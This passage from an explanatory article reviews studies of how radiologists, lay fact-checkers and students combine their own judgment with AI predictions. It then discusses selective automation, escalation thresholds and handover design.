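A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d), counting only what the AI's evidence added to their own. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In that model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image.

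Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, or odds of one to four. A shadow on the X-ray quadruples the odds, raising the chance to 50%. If the AI responded only to the same shadow, its prediction adds no information and the answer should stay at 50%. A radiologist who counted the shadow twice at full weight would arrive at 80%. With a b of 0.26, the result is 59%, which is closer to 50% but still too high. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

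In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people would always add something to the AI if they combined its information with their own perfectly. If they ignore the overlap between the two, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with their help. When the overlap is severe, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more capable than the person.

From the radiologists' results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They did not try this out with radiologists. The fact-checking experiment did test such policies, on lay participants:

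| Policy | Accuracy | Participants' time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

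Selective automation beat the AI alone by less than two percentage points, whether or not the estimate was shown. The escalated statements did not take unusually long. With the estimate shown, automating just over half of the statements saved 55% of participants' time, so the share of work saved isn't always smaller than the share of cases automated.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar rule on visual puzzles. Each group got ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six. Students working alone solved 24.6%. A group of 20 who saw the AI's answer and its probability for each option solved 60.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

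The researchers then calculated the results of a rule that used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were more than ten points apart, and the student's answer otherwise. This rule scored 69.5%. It followed 95% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for the students, but corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors (31.2% against the students' 37.5%).

The size of the gain is uncertain because it was estimated from ten puzzles and 20 students. Those students had also seen the AI's answer to every puzzle, so people who received only the puzzles on which the AI was unsure might have answered differently. Cohen and colleagues did not test the rule on a separate group.

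### Designing the handover

These results favour giving people information the AI lacks, such as a patient's history, over giving them its uncertain prediction, but what helps depends on the task. When Cohen and colleagues gave students logic questions from the American law school admission test, those who saw a written explanation from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. On the visual puzzles, explanations gave no significant benefit. In a smaller study of 27 students, explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy. An operator therefore needs to test the handover on its own escalated cases.

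The wording of a deferral message needs the same kind of test. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral expressed no opinion, and the form asked them to assess every possible cause, but they still missed more treatments. Escalating the whole patient, without showing the AI's other predictions, might avoid the problem, but the study did not test this.

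An operator can limit the queue by deciding the largest share of cases that people can handle and setting the threshold to match. Bondi and colleagues did this by searching for the range of AI scores that gave the highest expected accuracy without escalating more than a set share. A fixed share keeps the workload predictable only if the number of incoming cases is steady. The AI will also keep riskier cases when a batch is unusually hard. A fixed threshold keeps the standard for automated cases steady, but the queue grows when a batch is harder.

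When nobody is available, a case can wait or the AI can decide it after all. None of these experiments tested that choice, but Chow's rule extends to it. If c_d is the cost of the delay, c_l the cost of an escalation and c_w the cost of an error, and a person would eventually get the case right, then:

**Release the answer if p > 1 − (c_l + c_d)/c_w.**

Suppose an error is as bad as 100 escalations, so the usual threshold is 99% confidence. If waiting until morning is as bad as four escalations, on top of the escalation itself, the threshold for the night is 95%, and cases below it wait. The operator has to show that this looser threshold is safe enough before using it, as with the usual one.

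When a case cannot wait and a doubtful answer is not acceptable, the operator can choose a default action that does little harm whichever answer is correct, such as sending a patient for a full examination or temporarily blocking a suspicious payment. A default action is still an automated decision, so its mistakes count towards selective risk.
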